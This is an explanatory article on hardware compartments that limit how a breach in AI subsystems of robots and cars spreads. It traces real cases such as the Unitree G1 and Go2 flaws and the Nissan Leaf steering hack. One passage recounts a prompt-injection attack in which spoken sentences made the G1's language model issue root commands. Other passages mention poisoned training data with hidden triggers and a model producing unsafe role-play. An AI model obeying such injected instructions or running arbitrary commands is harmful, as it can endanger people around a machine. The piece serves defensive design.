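# Hardware compartments for AI subsystems in robots and vehicles

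## What hardware compartments are and what they are meant to stop

A hardware compartment is a part of a computer system that can use only the memory, devices and services its designers have granted it. The chip checks those limits while the software runs. Engineers build compartments so that a fault or break-in in one component does not spread to others. In robots and vehicles, the components that cause most concern are AI subsystems, each made up of a model and the software, drivers and specialised processor that run it. An AI subsystem, such as a voice assistant or the perception stack that finds people in a camera image, takes in large amounts of data from outside the machine. It often shares a computer with software that can access motors, brakes or steering.

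Programmers divided ordinary software this way long before they put language models in robots. OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, is a well-known example. But the practice is still far from common, according to *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a review of 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems. *SoK* defines compartmentalisation as a policy that separates a program into two or more domains, plus the enforcement of that policy while the program runs. The review covers divisions inside single programs, but the same definition applies to a whole machine. There, the policy is a boundary policy, meaning the written rules for which data, calls and commands may pass between compartments.

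### The computers inside a robot or car

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of robots and vehicles into four layers. The bottom layer holds the sensors, motors and power supplies. The second holds the operating system, drivers, internal networks and messaging software. The third holds perception, planning and the AI models, and the fourth is the cloud, which supplies updates and collects data. Information passes up from the sensors and commands pass back down to the motors, so an error in any layer can lead to a physical action.

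Most of the computing happens on a system-on-chip, a single chip that combines processors, accelerators, a memory controller and device interfaces. An accelerator is a processor specialised for neural networks or graphics, such as an NPU or GPU. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) describes a current example, a robot module with a GPU, a 14-core Arm processor and 128 GB of memory. It runs language models, models that interpret images, and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The developer kit also has two connectors for CAN (Controller Area Network), the message bus that carries commands to motors and brakes in many vehicles. The computer that interprets a spoken request can therefore be connected to the motors by a single cable.

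A smaller computer usually controls the motors. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a teardown of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. It has a low-level motor controller, a camera, a voice module and a processor for higher-level decisions. An internal network switch connects the more powerful parts, including an NVIDIA Orin NX computer and a laser scanner for navigation. Some machines also have a safety controller, a simple, separate computer that limits or stops motion regardless of the AI computer's commands. Chip makers now supply hardware for that role. NVIDIA's June 2026 brief on its IGX Thor platform describes a "safety island", a redundant set of processors on the main chip with its own power rail and clocks, and another safety microcontroller on the circuit board outside the module.

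Programs on these computers commonly exchange messages through ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a set of libraries and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. One program publishes camera detections or speed commands under a topic name, and other programs subscribe to that topic. ROS 2 sends these messages using a standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service). DDS has plugins for encryption, authentication and access control, but they are off by default, according to the ROS 2 documentation. Until the operator turns them on, a program that can join the network can generally publish anything.

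Such services can be closely linked. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that one supervising program on the Unitree G1 humanoid starts the walking controller, the voice interface, the chat client and the update service. The robot also keeps lasting connections to outside servers.

Cars reached a similar layout from the opposite direction. According to *A Comparison of ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform* (Hegerath, Klüner and colleagues, 2026), the most widely deployed arrangement is still one in which each electronic control unit has one job and several parallel buses, such as CAN, link the units by function. A central gateway filters messages between these internal networks. Newer designs group the units by their place in the car, give each group a zone controller, and connect the zones by Ethernet to a powerful central computer.

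The change matters because the older layout separated functions with almost no extra effort, since the radio and the brakes ran on different hardware. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) points out that a central controller may combine safety-critical and non-critical functions, which also concentrates their dependencies. At the CES trade show in 2024, Bosch's *CES world premiere* presented one system-on-chip that handles lane detection, automated parking and voice assistance. According to Computer Weekly's *CES 2026 rubber hits the road for Qualcomm automotive*, a 2026 Qualcomm platform goes further by running both a large AI model for the cockpit and a vision-language-action model for driver assistance. When functions share a chip, designers have to deliberately recreate the separation that different hardware used to provide.

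The example here is a small, invented robot that carries goods around a warehouse at up to 1.5 m/s. One system-on-chip runs its perception stack, route planner and voice assistant. A separate microcontroller drives the wheels, and a wireless link connects the robot to the warehouse's fleet software and the manufacturer's cloud.

### Which parts of an AI subsystem an attacker can take over

A good deal of ordinary software surrounds an AI model, and each piece gives an attacker something different, though discussion of AI security tends to centre on the model itself.

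| Part | What it does | What control of it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| File and model parsers | Turn stored models, maps, images or audio into data a program can use | Everything the surrounding program can reach, since parsers usually run inside it |
| Inference runtime | Carries out the model's calculations and hands work to the accelerator | The model, its inputs and its outputs, plus the program's other rights |
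| Driver | Passes work from programs to the accelerator, camera or other device | Often the operating-system kernel itself, where many drivers run with full privileges |
| Accelerator firmware | Runs on small control processors inside the accelerator | The accelerator's own access to memory, which may include other programs' data |
| Network service | Accepts messages, updates or remote commands | An entry point from outside the machine, with that service's rights |
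| The model's own behaviour | Produces labels, text, plans or movements | Influence over those outputs, without breaking any software |

Taking over a parser or a driver usually means getting the machine to run the attacker's code, but an attacker can steer a model's behaviour without doing that. Feng and colleagues describe how an attacker can poison training data to leave a hidden trigger in the model, or plant instructions where the deployed model will read them.

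Evidence from commercial robots suggests that the software around the model deserves at least as much attention as the model itself. Huang and colleagues found ten vulnerabilities in the Go2. One was that the language model's safety rules held unevenly across languages, while most of the others were in wireless set-up, passwords, the phone app, cloud accounts and firmware access. The researchers concluded that the dominant risks came from the infrastructure around the model. The proportions may well differ in other products, but Mayoral-Vilches's analysis of the G1 also points to the surrounding software, listing known flaws in a camera driver and in boot software for the robot's main chip.

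### Least privilege, blast radius and lateral movement

Hardware compartments are based on least privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They also observed that designers can use the principle to decide where to install firewalls. Two of their other principles describe how to put least privilege into practice. Under fail-safe defaults, access is denied by default and each permission needs a reason. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery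 and maintenance.

In the example robot, the perception stack needs camera frames and a place to write its list of detected objects. It doesn't need the microphone, the keys that verify software updates or the wheel controller's settings, so under least privilege it is denied access to all three, even though nobody expects it to try using them.

How much hardware compartments achieve depends on the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can read, change or stop after taking over one component. In *Compartmentalisation Workshop*, Laurie and Chisnall reduce it to three questions a designer can ask about any component: what breaks if it crashes, what breaks if an attacker compromises it, and what leaks in either case.

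Suppose the example robot's voice assistant runs under the same user account as the route planner, on a ROS 2 network with security off. An attacker who controls the assistant can record speech, read the planner's files, stop the planner and publish speed commands. Now suppose the assistant has its own compartment, with access only to the microphone, the loudspeaker, a fixed share of memory and processor time, and one channel for sending requests to the planner. The attacker can still record speech, silence the assistant and send false requests, but can no longer directly read the planner's files or publish speed commands.

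Reading, changing and stopping correspond to the three properties that Lefeuvre and colleagues use to compare designs. Confidentiality means that code in a compartment cannot read outside it, integrity that it cannot write outside it, and availability that it cannot stop other compartments from running normally. Integrity comes first, because a component that can overwrite its neighbour can usually also stop it. A design may provide one property without another, so a buyer learns little from the word "isolated" on a data sheet until the maker specifies which properties the product enforces.

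Attackers seldom stop at the first component they compromise. Moving from there to other components is called lateral movement. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard car example, in which an intruder enters through the infotainment system and works towards a safety-critical function such as collision avoidance. Each step uses either rights that the last compromised component already had or a flaw in something it could contact. Compartments are meant to limit the rights each component has and the flaws it can reach.

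Researchers know less about how attacks spread between subsystems than about where they start. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) reviews 89 studies on humanoid robot security, only a few of which examined attacks spanning more than one subsystem or layer.

### Sandbox, safebox and mutual distrust

A boundary between two components can protect either side or both. Lefeuvre and colleagues call these arrangements trust models, and observe that each can be built from one or more of three basic ones.

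A sandbox protects the rest of the system from a component the designer distrusts by restricting only that component's rights. In the example robot, a natural candidate is the parser that reads floor maps downloaded from the fleet software, since a malformed file might let an attacker take it over. A sandboxed parser can only read the file and return a map. The sandbox does not protect the parser from the rest of the robot, which may still be able to read and alter its memory.

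A safebox protects a small component that the designer trusts from everything around it, which the designer does not trust. The example robot holds a secret key that proves its identity to the maker's cloud. A safebox can hold the key and the few routines that use it, so that other software can request signatures but never read the key. An intruder who controls the main operating system could still request signatures, but could not copy the key to another machine.

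Mutual distrust is an arrangement that protects each side from the other. Suppose a warehouse installs a parcel-recognition model from an outside supplier on its robot. The supplier does not want the robot's other software to copy the model, and the warehouse does not want the supplier's code to read its floor plans or stock records. Each side gets its own memory, and they exchange only camera images and parcel labels. This arrangement is the hardest to design because the designer must treat every message in either direction as suspect.

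The choice of which component to sandbox determines which failures the boundary covers. Sandboxing the perception stack limits what that stack can do to the planner if it is hijacked, but it does not stop a hijacked planner from tampering with perception.

### What "hardware-enforced" means

A program can check its own behaviour, but an attacker who takes over the program can remove the check. Hardware enforcement puts the check in the chip, where the program cannot change it.

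Saltzer and Schroeder explain the idea with a simple mechanism. A special register in the processor holds two numbers: a base, which is the lowest memory address the current program may use, and a bound, which sets how far beyond the base it may go. If the base is 40,000 and the bound is 10,000, the program can access address 45,000 but not 75,000. A circuit on the path to memory checks every reference against these limits, whatever the program's code tries to do.

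If any program could load those two numbers, there would be no protection. The processor therefore keeps one more bit of state, the privileged bit, and lets software change the register only when that bit is on. Only one program, the supervisor, runs with it on. An ordinary program can switch the bit on only through an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor at a planned entry point, so the program's own code never runs with the privilege.

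The hardware enforces rules that software sets, so if the supervisor loads the wrong numbers, the circuit will enforce the wrong numbers. An operating-system kernel or a hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one computer) now does the supervisor's job. Modern chips have far richer checks than one base and one bound, but they still depend on that software being correct.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the separation between compartments to hold. According to Lefeuvre and colleagues, it typically includes the processor and the software that manages the compartments, and in some designs a compiler, a kernel or extra libraries. It also includes software that runs before the supervisor. The boot flaws on Mayoral-Vilches's list matter because code that gets in at that stage can change the rules before anything enforces them. Saltzer and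 Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small because normal use rarely exercises a forbidden path, so a mistake that opens one goes unnoticed unless somebody reads the code line by line. Nobody can do that for a trusted computing base of many millions of lines.

A check on the processor's memory requests does not cover devices that reach memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). Accelerators and cameras on AI computers routinely use DMA. Maheshwari notes that camera data on the Jetson Thor can stream straight into GPU memory. Such devices need their own check, usually a unit called an IOMMU that limits which memory each device can access.

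### Unauthorised access and harmful permitted commands

Suppose an attacker takes over the example robot's route planner. The planner's compartment lets it read the map and the list of detected objects, and send the wheel controller a direction and a speed of up to 1.5 m/s. If the boundaries hold, the attacker cannot read the secret key, rewrite the wheel controller's software or switch off the safety controller. But the attacker can still send "straight ahead, 1.5 m/s" while a person stands in front of the robot. Compartments block unauthorised access, so they do not stop a harmful command like this one, which comes from the right sender on a permitted channel, in the right format and within the speed limit.

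Even an uncompromised planner will drive towards a person if a hijacked perception stack leaves that person out of its list of objects. Security researchers call a component in the planner's position a confused deputy, because someone else's bad input leads it to misuse its legitimate authority. For this reason, Lefeuvre and colleagues treat checking whatever crosses a boundary as a key problem of compartmentalisation. A language model that obeys instructions hidden in a printed sign creates the same difficulty, since no program has accessed memory it was not allowed to access.

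Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a narrow concentration on protection mechanisms "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole". On a moving machine, that false confidence can lead to a collision. At 1.5 m/s, the example robot travels 15 cm in a tenth of a second. A rule that checks only a command's sender and format will allow a dangerous command if both are valid. A rule that also compares the requested speed with the distance to the nearest obstacle can block it, provided the distance comes from a sensor that neither the planner nor the perception stack can alter.

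## Tracing how a breach spreads through an existing robot or car

An engineer can work out a component's blast radius in a finished machine on paper. The engineer lists the components, draws an arrow from each one to any other it can write to, command or restart, and follows the arrows from each entry point for outside data to the motors, brakes or steering. Security engineers call this drawing an attack graph.

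### Drawing and following the arrows

The list needs every part that an attacker could take over separately, including programs, chips that run their own software, and outside parties such as the phone app and the manufacturer's cloud. The arrows show what a component can do, even if it never does so in normal use. Programs that share a user account can overwrite each other's files, so they get arrows to each other, as the example robot's voice assistant and route planner would. Five such programs make 5 × 4 = 20 arrows.

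Restarting a program counts because the interruption alone can cause harm. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, notes that four-legged robots correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and that a 50-millisecond delay can make one miss its footing on a staircase. An attacker who can only restart the walking program could therefore still make the robot fall.

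Some arrows are easy to overlook. A program that saves a file may control any program that opens or runs the file, perhaps days later. A program that can read a secret key gains an arrow to everything the key lets its holder control. A device with direct memory access may be able to alter software it never exchanges messages with, as in the Unisoc modem attack.

It also helps to mark how much control each arrow gives the sender over the receiver. Some arrows let the sender run its own code inside the receiver, so an attacker who controls the sender can also use all the receiver's arrows. Others carry only requests, like those from the example robot's planner to its wheel controller, so the attacker can trigger only the actions the receiver's code allows. However, a flaw in how that code reads requests can let the attacker take over the receiver.

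Once the engineer has traced a path to an actuator, they can ask what would have removed each arrow on it. If the attacker used memory, files or privileges that the component didn't need, a compartment would have helped. If the receiver acted on a message without verifying who sent it, the missing protection was authentication, and a compartment around the receiver would still have let the message in. If a gateway forwarded a message that the sender had no reason to send, its rules were too permissive. Designers cannot assume that one of these protections makes up for the lack of another. Sabouri observes that authentication in one layer of a robot's communications does not automatically extend to adjacent layers.

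### The Unitree G1's computers and services

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot that weighs about 35 kg. The EDU version, which Unitree sells to developers, has knee motors that produce up to 120 newton-metres of torque. It has two onboard computers, according to Unitree's documentation. PC1 runs the company's motion-control program and is closed to customers, who can install their own software only on PC2. OpenMind's set-up guide lists PC1 as a Rockchip computer and PC2 as an NVIDIA Orin with 16 GB of memory. The basic G1 lacks PC2, according to Unitree's specifications.

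In the 2025 Alias Robotics teardown, Mayoral-Vilches described a supervising program that manages 26 services, of which three are for testing and one is disabled. The voice interface used 1.15 GB, or 14.2% of the computer's memory, which implies a total of about 8 GB and matches the Rockchip board. His list of programs running on that computer also includes the walking controller and the AI chat service, so the chat service shares a computer and an operating system with the software that keeps the robot upright.

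The main arrows in the EDU version look like this:

| Component | Computer | What it can write to, command or restart |
|---|---|---|
| Walking controller | PC1 | The joint motors |
| Supervising program | PC1 | Starts, stops and restarts the other services |
| AI chat service | PC1 | Saves uploaded files; connects to an outside server |
| Script runner | PC1 | Runs scripts with full rights over the computer |
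| Bluetooth set-up service | PC1 | Changes the robot's Wi-Fi settings |
| Phone-app bridge | PC1 | Passes messages from outside onto the internal network |
| Update service | PC1 | Replaces the robot's software |
| Customer's programs | PC2 | Send movement commands to PC1 over the internal network |

The two computers have separate processors and memory, and this hardware boundary prevents a program on PC2 from overwriting the walking controller's memory on PC1. However, Unitree tells developers that a program on PC2, or on a laptop plugged into the robot's shoulder, can control the robot's movement over DDS. According to Unitree's guide to basic motion development, developers can also set the speed, position and torque of individual joint motors. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that these internal DDS messages are unencrypted.

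The boundary is also poorly placed for containing AI. It separates the customer's software from Unitree's, but Unitree's own chat and voice services are on the same side as motion control. An attacker who gets in through the chat service therefore starts on the motion control computer, which a designer would most want to protect.

Mayoral-Vilches judged the security architecture of Unitree's G1 to be probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far. The robot encrypts its configuration files in two layers and generates new credentials each time it starts. He broke one layer, which used the same key on every G1, but not the other. Encrypted configuration files make the robot harder to copy or study, but they do little to limit a program already running on it.

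### UniPwn and the way in through Bluetooth

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw called UniPwn on 20 September 2025. It affected Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 four-legged robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The entry point was the Bluetooth service that owners use to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi.

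An attacker within Bluetooth range could pass as an authorised user because every affected robot used the same built-in encryption keys. The set-up software then ran part of the Wi-Fi details as a command under root, the account with full rights over the computer. On the G1, nothing between the radio and the walking controller stops such an attack.

A compartment could not have fixed the shared keys, which were an authentication fault, but it could have reduced the damage. The set-up service needs permission to change only a few network settings to connect the robot to Wi-Fi, so if it had been confined, an attacker who took it over could have gained control of those settings and little else. The attacker could still have moved the robot onto a hostile network and, if the robot's internal network accepted unauthenticated messages, might then have had a second route to the motors.

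Makris and Finisterre warned that the flaw could also let a breach spread between robots, since an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. The risk extended across models because Unitree's robots share a common firmware base, according to *CVE-2025-35027* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

The two researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon. Researchers have since found more serious flaws in the same part of the robot.

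### The two flaws published in August 2026

On 27 August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to gain root access on the G1 EDU, in work known as UniBLEed. Both affect firmware up to version 1.5.2, and one passes through an AI subsystem.

*CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces that route through three weaknesses. The phone-app bridge accepted messages from the local network without checking who sent them. Any program on the computer could read a stored secret key. The AI chat service, which lets users upload documents for the robot to draw on in conversation, did not confine uploaded files to their own folder. An attacker could place a file among the scripts that the script runner trusted, then use unauthenticated internal messages to run it as root.

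The decisive arrow on the attack graph runs from the chat service to the script runner's folder. The chat service didn't need that access to hold conversations. A compartment that gave the chat service its own storage would have removed the arrow and blocked this route to root. Ordinary file permissions might also have been enough if the chat service had run under a restricted account. Neither measure would have fixed the bridge. An attacker who could still send messages over the internal network might have been able to move the robot without becoming root, because developers' programs control it over the same kind of network.

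The language model played no part in this attack. The flaw was in the upload function around it, and a photo storage program could have had the same flaw. The chat service mattered in tracing the breach because of where it ran and what it could write to.

The second route, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), starts over Bluetooth and needs no pairing. According to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), the robot would give any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key, on the assumption that only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. But the cloud would decrypt it for anyone with a free account, without checking whether that account owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and then exploit a memory error in the Bluetooth service to run commands as root. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root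 RCE* (2026) confirms that this route ends on the locomotion computer, PC1.

Here the attacker crossed a cloud boundary before reaching any boundary inside the robot, and no chip in the G1 could have made the cloud check who owned the robot. But the last step depended on the Bluetooth service having far more rights than it needed. If that service had run in a compartment with access only to the radio and the network settings, the memory error would have given the attacker control of the compartment but not access to the walking controller's memory.

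Between July and early August 2026, Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud, which closed the route to other people's robots. Owners could still recover their own G1's key through an account linked to it. The memory error and the missing pairing requirement are in the robot's firmware, and as of 28 August The Hacker News had found no Unitree guidance confirming a release that fixes either. Unitree cooperated this time, paying Laflamme $5,000, and he described the process as close to ideal.

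Laflamme argued that an attacker with root access could alter the robot's perception and movement software and turn off collision detection. He also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another G1 nearby. He tested this on only two robots in one room, so nobody yet knows how well the attack would spread through a warehouse with dozens of them.

### An attack through the AI model itself

In December 2025, at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a way to get root on the G1 by talking to it. Heise online's *39C3* reports that the robot uses a large language model to turn spoken requests into actions. The researchers found sentences that made the model issue operating-system commands, which the robot ran with root privileges. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides or phrases instructions so that a model obeys them.

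A compartment suits this case because a voice assistant may need to make the robot wave or walk forward, but it doesn't need to run arbitrary commands as root. If its compartment offered only a short list of movements, the same sentences could have caused only an unwanted wave or step. That may still be dangerous next to a staircase, but the attacker would not get the camera feed, the stored keys or the ability to rewrite the walking controller.

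The same team took control of robots that were not theirs through the G1's handheld remote control, which uses a radio link with no encryption and very weak authentication. A compartment would not stop this attack, because the walking controller receives ordinary movement commands through the channel intended for them. Unitree told the researchers that it could fix the flaw only in the next generation of hardware, so robots already sold will keep it. *Skynet Starter Kit*, by Qu, Xu and Xiao, also reports a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, which again bypasses the divisions inside the robot.

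### The same faults in the Unitree Go2

In December 2025, Huang and colleagues published ten vulnerabilities in the four-legged Go2 robot. Tracing how a breach could spread from each one shows that they need quite different remedies.

The shortest path began with remote login. The Go2 came with a standard user name and a trivial password that the owner never had to change. Anyone on the same Wi-Fi network could log in and, in the researchers' assessment, modify the control software or disable safety functions. The main fault was weak authentication, and a compartment could have helped only if the login had given access only to an area without permission to make those changes.

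Another path started outside the robot, in Unitree's phone app. The app ran a relay service that accepted movement commands from any other app on the phone and forwarded them to the Go2, making the relay a confused deputy. A boundary inside the robot would have let these commands through because they arrived from the owner's genuine app.

A third fault undermined the trusted computing base. Someone with physical access to the robot could connect a cable and read or replace all the software in its main storage without a password. The remedy is secure boot, in which the chip refuses to start software that lacks a valid digital signature from the manufacturer.

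By contrast, the flaw in the Go2's language model produced insults and unsafe role-play in Chinese, but no movement. Huang and colleagues warn that such a flaw could become dangerous where speech also controls the robot's actions, but their test showed only the conversation. They advise isolating the safety-critical path to the motors from user-facing software and authenticating the commands sent along it, both of which the Go2 needed.

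GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists a later flaw in several Go2 firmware versions, which did not authenticate messages on the internal network. An attacker on that network could store a program on the robot and assign it to a button on the handheld controller. The program did nothing until the owner pressed the button, then ran as root. The button assignment also survived a restart. A compartment that denied root to user-written programs would have limited the damage, while authentication would have stopped the attacker from storing the program.

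A breach can also spread through updates, since an update can replace almost any software on the machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warns that attackers could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates and alter the files. The flaw appeared to affect every Unitree model on sale in February 2026. At that time nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered update onto a robot, so this route was a serious possibility but had not been demonstrated.

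### From infotainment to steering in the Nissan Leaf

The robots had few internal boundaries between the entry point and the motors. The 2020 Nissan Leaf had several, but researchers from the security company PCAutomotive still reached its steering from its infotainment system. They developed the attack on a test bench they had built from salvaged car parts, and Evdokimov and Motspan (2025) presented it at the Black Hat Asia conference in *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*.

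The path had four main stages:

1. A flaw in the infotainment system's Bluetooth software gave the attackers control of its main chip.
2. From there they took over a separate microcontroller, which handles the infotainment unit's CAN messages.
3. The microcontroller sent messages to the car's gateway, which forwarded some of them to other internal networks.
4. The driver-assistance unit accepted one of those messages and turned the steering wheel.

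The first break-in required the attackers to be within Bluetooth range. After that, they kept access through the car's mobile connection and could control the car over the internet. According to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025), they could record conversations, track the car and operate its doors, lights and wipers. They could also turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) reports that the attack did not reach the throttle or brakes, so CyberInsider overstates the result when it calls it complete remote control.

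The microcontroller at the second stage was already a hardware compartment. It had its own processor and software, and the infotainment chip could reach it only through a dedicated link. But the software that read messages from that link could not safely handle a hostile sender. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), certain requests from the infotainment chip caused a memory error in the microcontroller, so an attacker who controlled the infotainment chip could run code on the microcontroller.

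The gateway was the next chance to stop the attack. CyberInsider lists poor filtering between the car's networks among the findings, which let a compromised infotainment unit send commands to the driver-assistance unit. A gateway that blocked those commands would probably have protected the steering even after the attackers took over both infotainment chips. Adding another compartment to the infotainment unit would have helped less, unless it also restricted which CAN messages the unit could send.

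PCAutomotive began reporting the flaws in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024. Nissan declined to tell SecurityWeek which countermeasures it had taken, so owners cannot know from its statement whether it has changed the gateway rules.

In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely entered a Jeep Cherokee's infotainment system through its mobile connection. A separate chip stood between infotainment and the car's controls, but it accepted new software without verifying where it came from. They replaced the software on this chip, which could send CAN messages, and interfered with the steering, brakes and transmission. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. *Over-the-Air*, from Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes remote attacks on Tesla cars in 2016 and 2017 and studies the gateway and the Autopilot unit in detail.

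### Demonstrations and malicious attacks

Researchers carried out all these attacks as demonstrations, and most used ordinary software flaws such as shared passwords, unchecked file names and memory errors. Only the spoken attack on the G1 gained control of the computer by manipulating an AI model. Someone tracing a breach through a robot should therefore start with its Bluetooth, update and upload services, and treat the model as one more entry point.

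The published accounts of these flaws report no confirmed malicious takeover of a G1, a Go2 or a Leaf. GCVE (2025) lists the exploitation of UniPwn as a proof of concept, meaning working attack code rather than known criminal use. Surve and colleagues, in their 2025 review of humanoid security, also knew of no major, publicly documented attack on a humanoid. This is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids were at work outside trials at the time, and an owner might not notice an intruder copying camera images.

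The cases are also better evidence about Unitree than about robots in general. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on the company because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain. Other manufacturers have made different choices. Sabouri notes that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own cryptographic keys, so a key taken from one would not open the others. To learn what an attacker could reach inside a single Spot, an engineer would still have to draw the arrows for that robot too.

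## Deciding where to put the boundaries

When engineers design a new machine, they choose the paths a breach could take through it by deciding which software shares a compartment and which must exchange messages across a boundary. Engineers who trace a breach through a finished machine have to work with the paths already there.

### Criteria for splitting a system

Designers weigh six properties of a component: its exposure to outside data, the harm an attacker could do with it, its supplier, how often it changes, its deadlines and how much data it shares. The first four are usually reasons to separate two components.

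Exposure is how much of a component's input an outsider can influence. In *Securing the AI-Enabled Software-defined Vehicle*, a blog post from the chip designer Arm, Jones names the digital cockpit as the most exposed part of a car because it handles cloud connections, phones, USB devices and downloaded apps. Exposure matters most in combination with potential harm. A music app is easy to attack but can do little damage by itself. If it shares memory with steering software, however, an attacker can use the app to reach the steering and do great damage, even if the steering software has no outside connection.

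The supplier matters because, as Jones points out, one vehicle chip may now run software from companies that do not trust each other. Lefeuvre and colleagues consider a whole library or package a sensible unit to distrust if the worry is that a supplier's code might arrive already tampered with.

Update frequency matters because each change can disturb anything else in the same compartment. A voice assistant might change every two weeks, while an assessor may have approved the motor software on the understanding that it would stay the same. Robot makers will also have to issue updates for longer. From December 2027, anyone selling connected products in the EU must supply free security updates, generally for at least five years, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.

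Components that have tight deadlines or share large volumes of data are usually better kept together, because crossing a boundary takes time and copying data takes more. *DAVOS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements from a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Getting from perception to a decision took 521.91 milliseconds on average, of which ROS 2 messaging accounted for 369.45 milliseconds, or 71%. A car at 50 km/h travels about 5 metres in the messaging time alone. Deadlines can also be a reason to separate components. For example, motor software that must run every millisecond is safer on a different processor from a language model that may keep its processor busy for seconds.

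### When the criteria conflict

Perception and planning are the standard difficult case. Perception is exposed because anyone can put an object or a printed sign in front of a camera, while the planner receives only processed data. That difference is a reason to put them in separate compartments, but if they share large image buffers, keeping them together is faster.

Wang and colleagues put speed first. In their design, the camera software writes images straight into shared memory, and other programs attach to it by name to read them. The memory holds two buffers, so the camera software can fill one while the readers use the other, and no reader gets a half-finished image. Optional checksums catch corrupted data. These measures handle unlucky timing and damaged data well, but they don't control who may write to the buffers, and a hijacked reader with write access could alter the images.

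A designer can often avoid the conflict by moving the boundary to a point where less data crosses it. Suppose the example robot has two cameras, each producing 30 images a second at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and 3 bytes per pixel. Together they produce about 373 megabytes a second. The planner needs only a map of which parts of the floor are free. A map of the surrounding 10 × 10 metres, divided into 5-centimetre squares, has 40,000 squares. At one byte per square and 30 maps a second, that comes to 1.2 megabytes a second, about 300 times less than the images, which the robot can easily copy. The image buffers then stay inside the perception compartment, and only the map leaves it.

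Some AI systems, such as vision-language-action models, have no such narrow point because a single model handles both perception and planning. The designer can still put a boundary at the model's output, but must then assume that anything in the camera's view could influence that output.

The conflict is sharper for the update service, which is highly exposed and can also replace any software on the machine. The designer can divide the job between the network software, which downloads the update, and separate start-up software, which verifies the manufacturer's signature and installs the update. An attacker who takes over the network software could still withhold an update, but could not install a forged one without also defeating the signature check.

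### The example robot in five compartments

These criteria lead to five compartments for the warehouse robot. The update intervals and deadlines below are assumptions for this invented machine.

| Compartment | Data from outside | Harm an attacker could do with it | Updates | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and updates | Messages from the fleet software and the cloud | Send false delivery jobs, steal passwords, withhold updates | Monthly | Seconds |
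| Language assistant | Speech from anyone nearby | Eavesdrop, send false requests | Every two weeks | 1 second |
| Perception | Camera images | Hide a person from the planner | Every three months | 33 milliseconds |
| Planner | None directly | Drive the robot at a person | Twice a year | 100 milliseconds |
| Motor control | None directly | Ignore the speed limit | Rarely | 1 millisecond |

Motor control already has its own microcontroller. The other four compartments share the main chip. While it is working, this robot needs only six of the 20 possible one-way channels between the five compartments. The network compartment sends jobs to the planner and receives status reports from it. The assistant sends requests to the planner, and perception sends the planner the floor map. The planner sends speed and direction to motor control, which returns the measured wheel speeds.

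The assistant is better kept out of the network compartment, even though both are exposed and neither has a tight deadline. If they were merged, an attacker who gained control through the assistant would have both a microphone and an internet connection. With the two apart, the attacker can still record conversations but has no direct way to send them out of the building. The attacker could only leak them slowly, through requests to the planner, which might repeat those requests in its status reports.

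The next table compares what an attacker can do with the assistant before and after the split. Before the split, all four programs on the main chip run under one user account, with ROS 2's security features off.

| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Microphone audio, camera images, floor maps, delivery records, stored passwords and keys | Microphone audio, the assistant's own model and conversation log |
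| Write | The other programs' files and settings, the floor map, speed commands to the wheels | The assistant's own files, sound from the loudspeaker, requests to the planner |
| Stop | The assistant, network service, perception and planner | The assistant |

The right-hand column holds only if the designer also divides the accelerator and limits the assistant to a fixed share of processor time. The assistant and perception both use the accelerator, so the attacker may otherwise be able to reach camera images through it. Without a fixed share of processor time, the assistant could slow perception down without touching its memory.

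### How finely to divide the software

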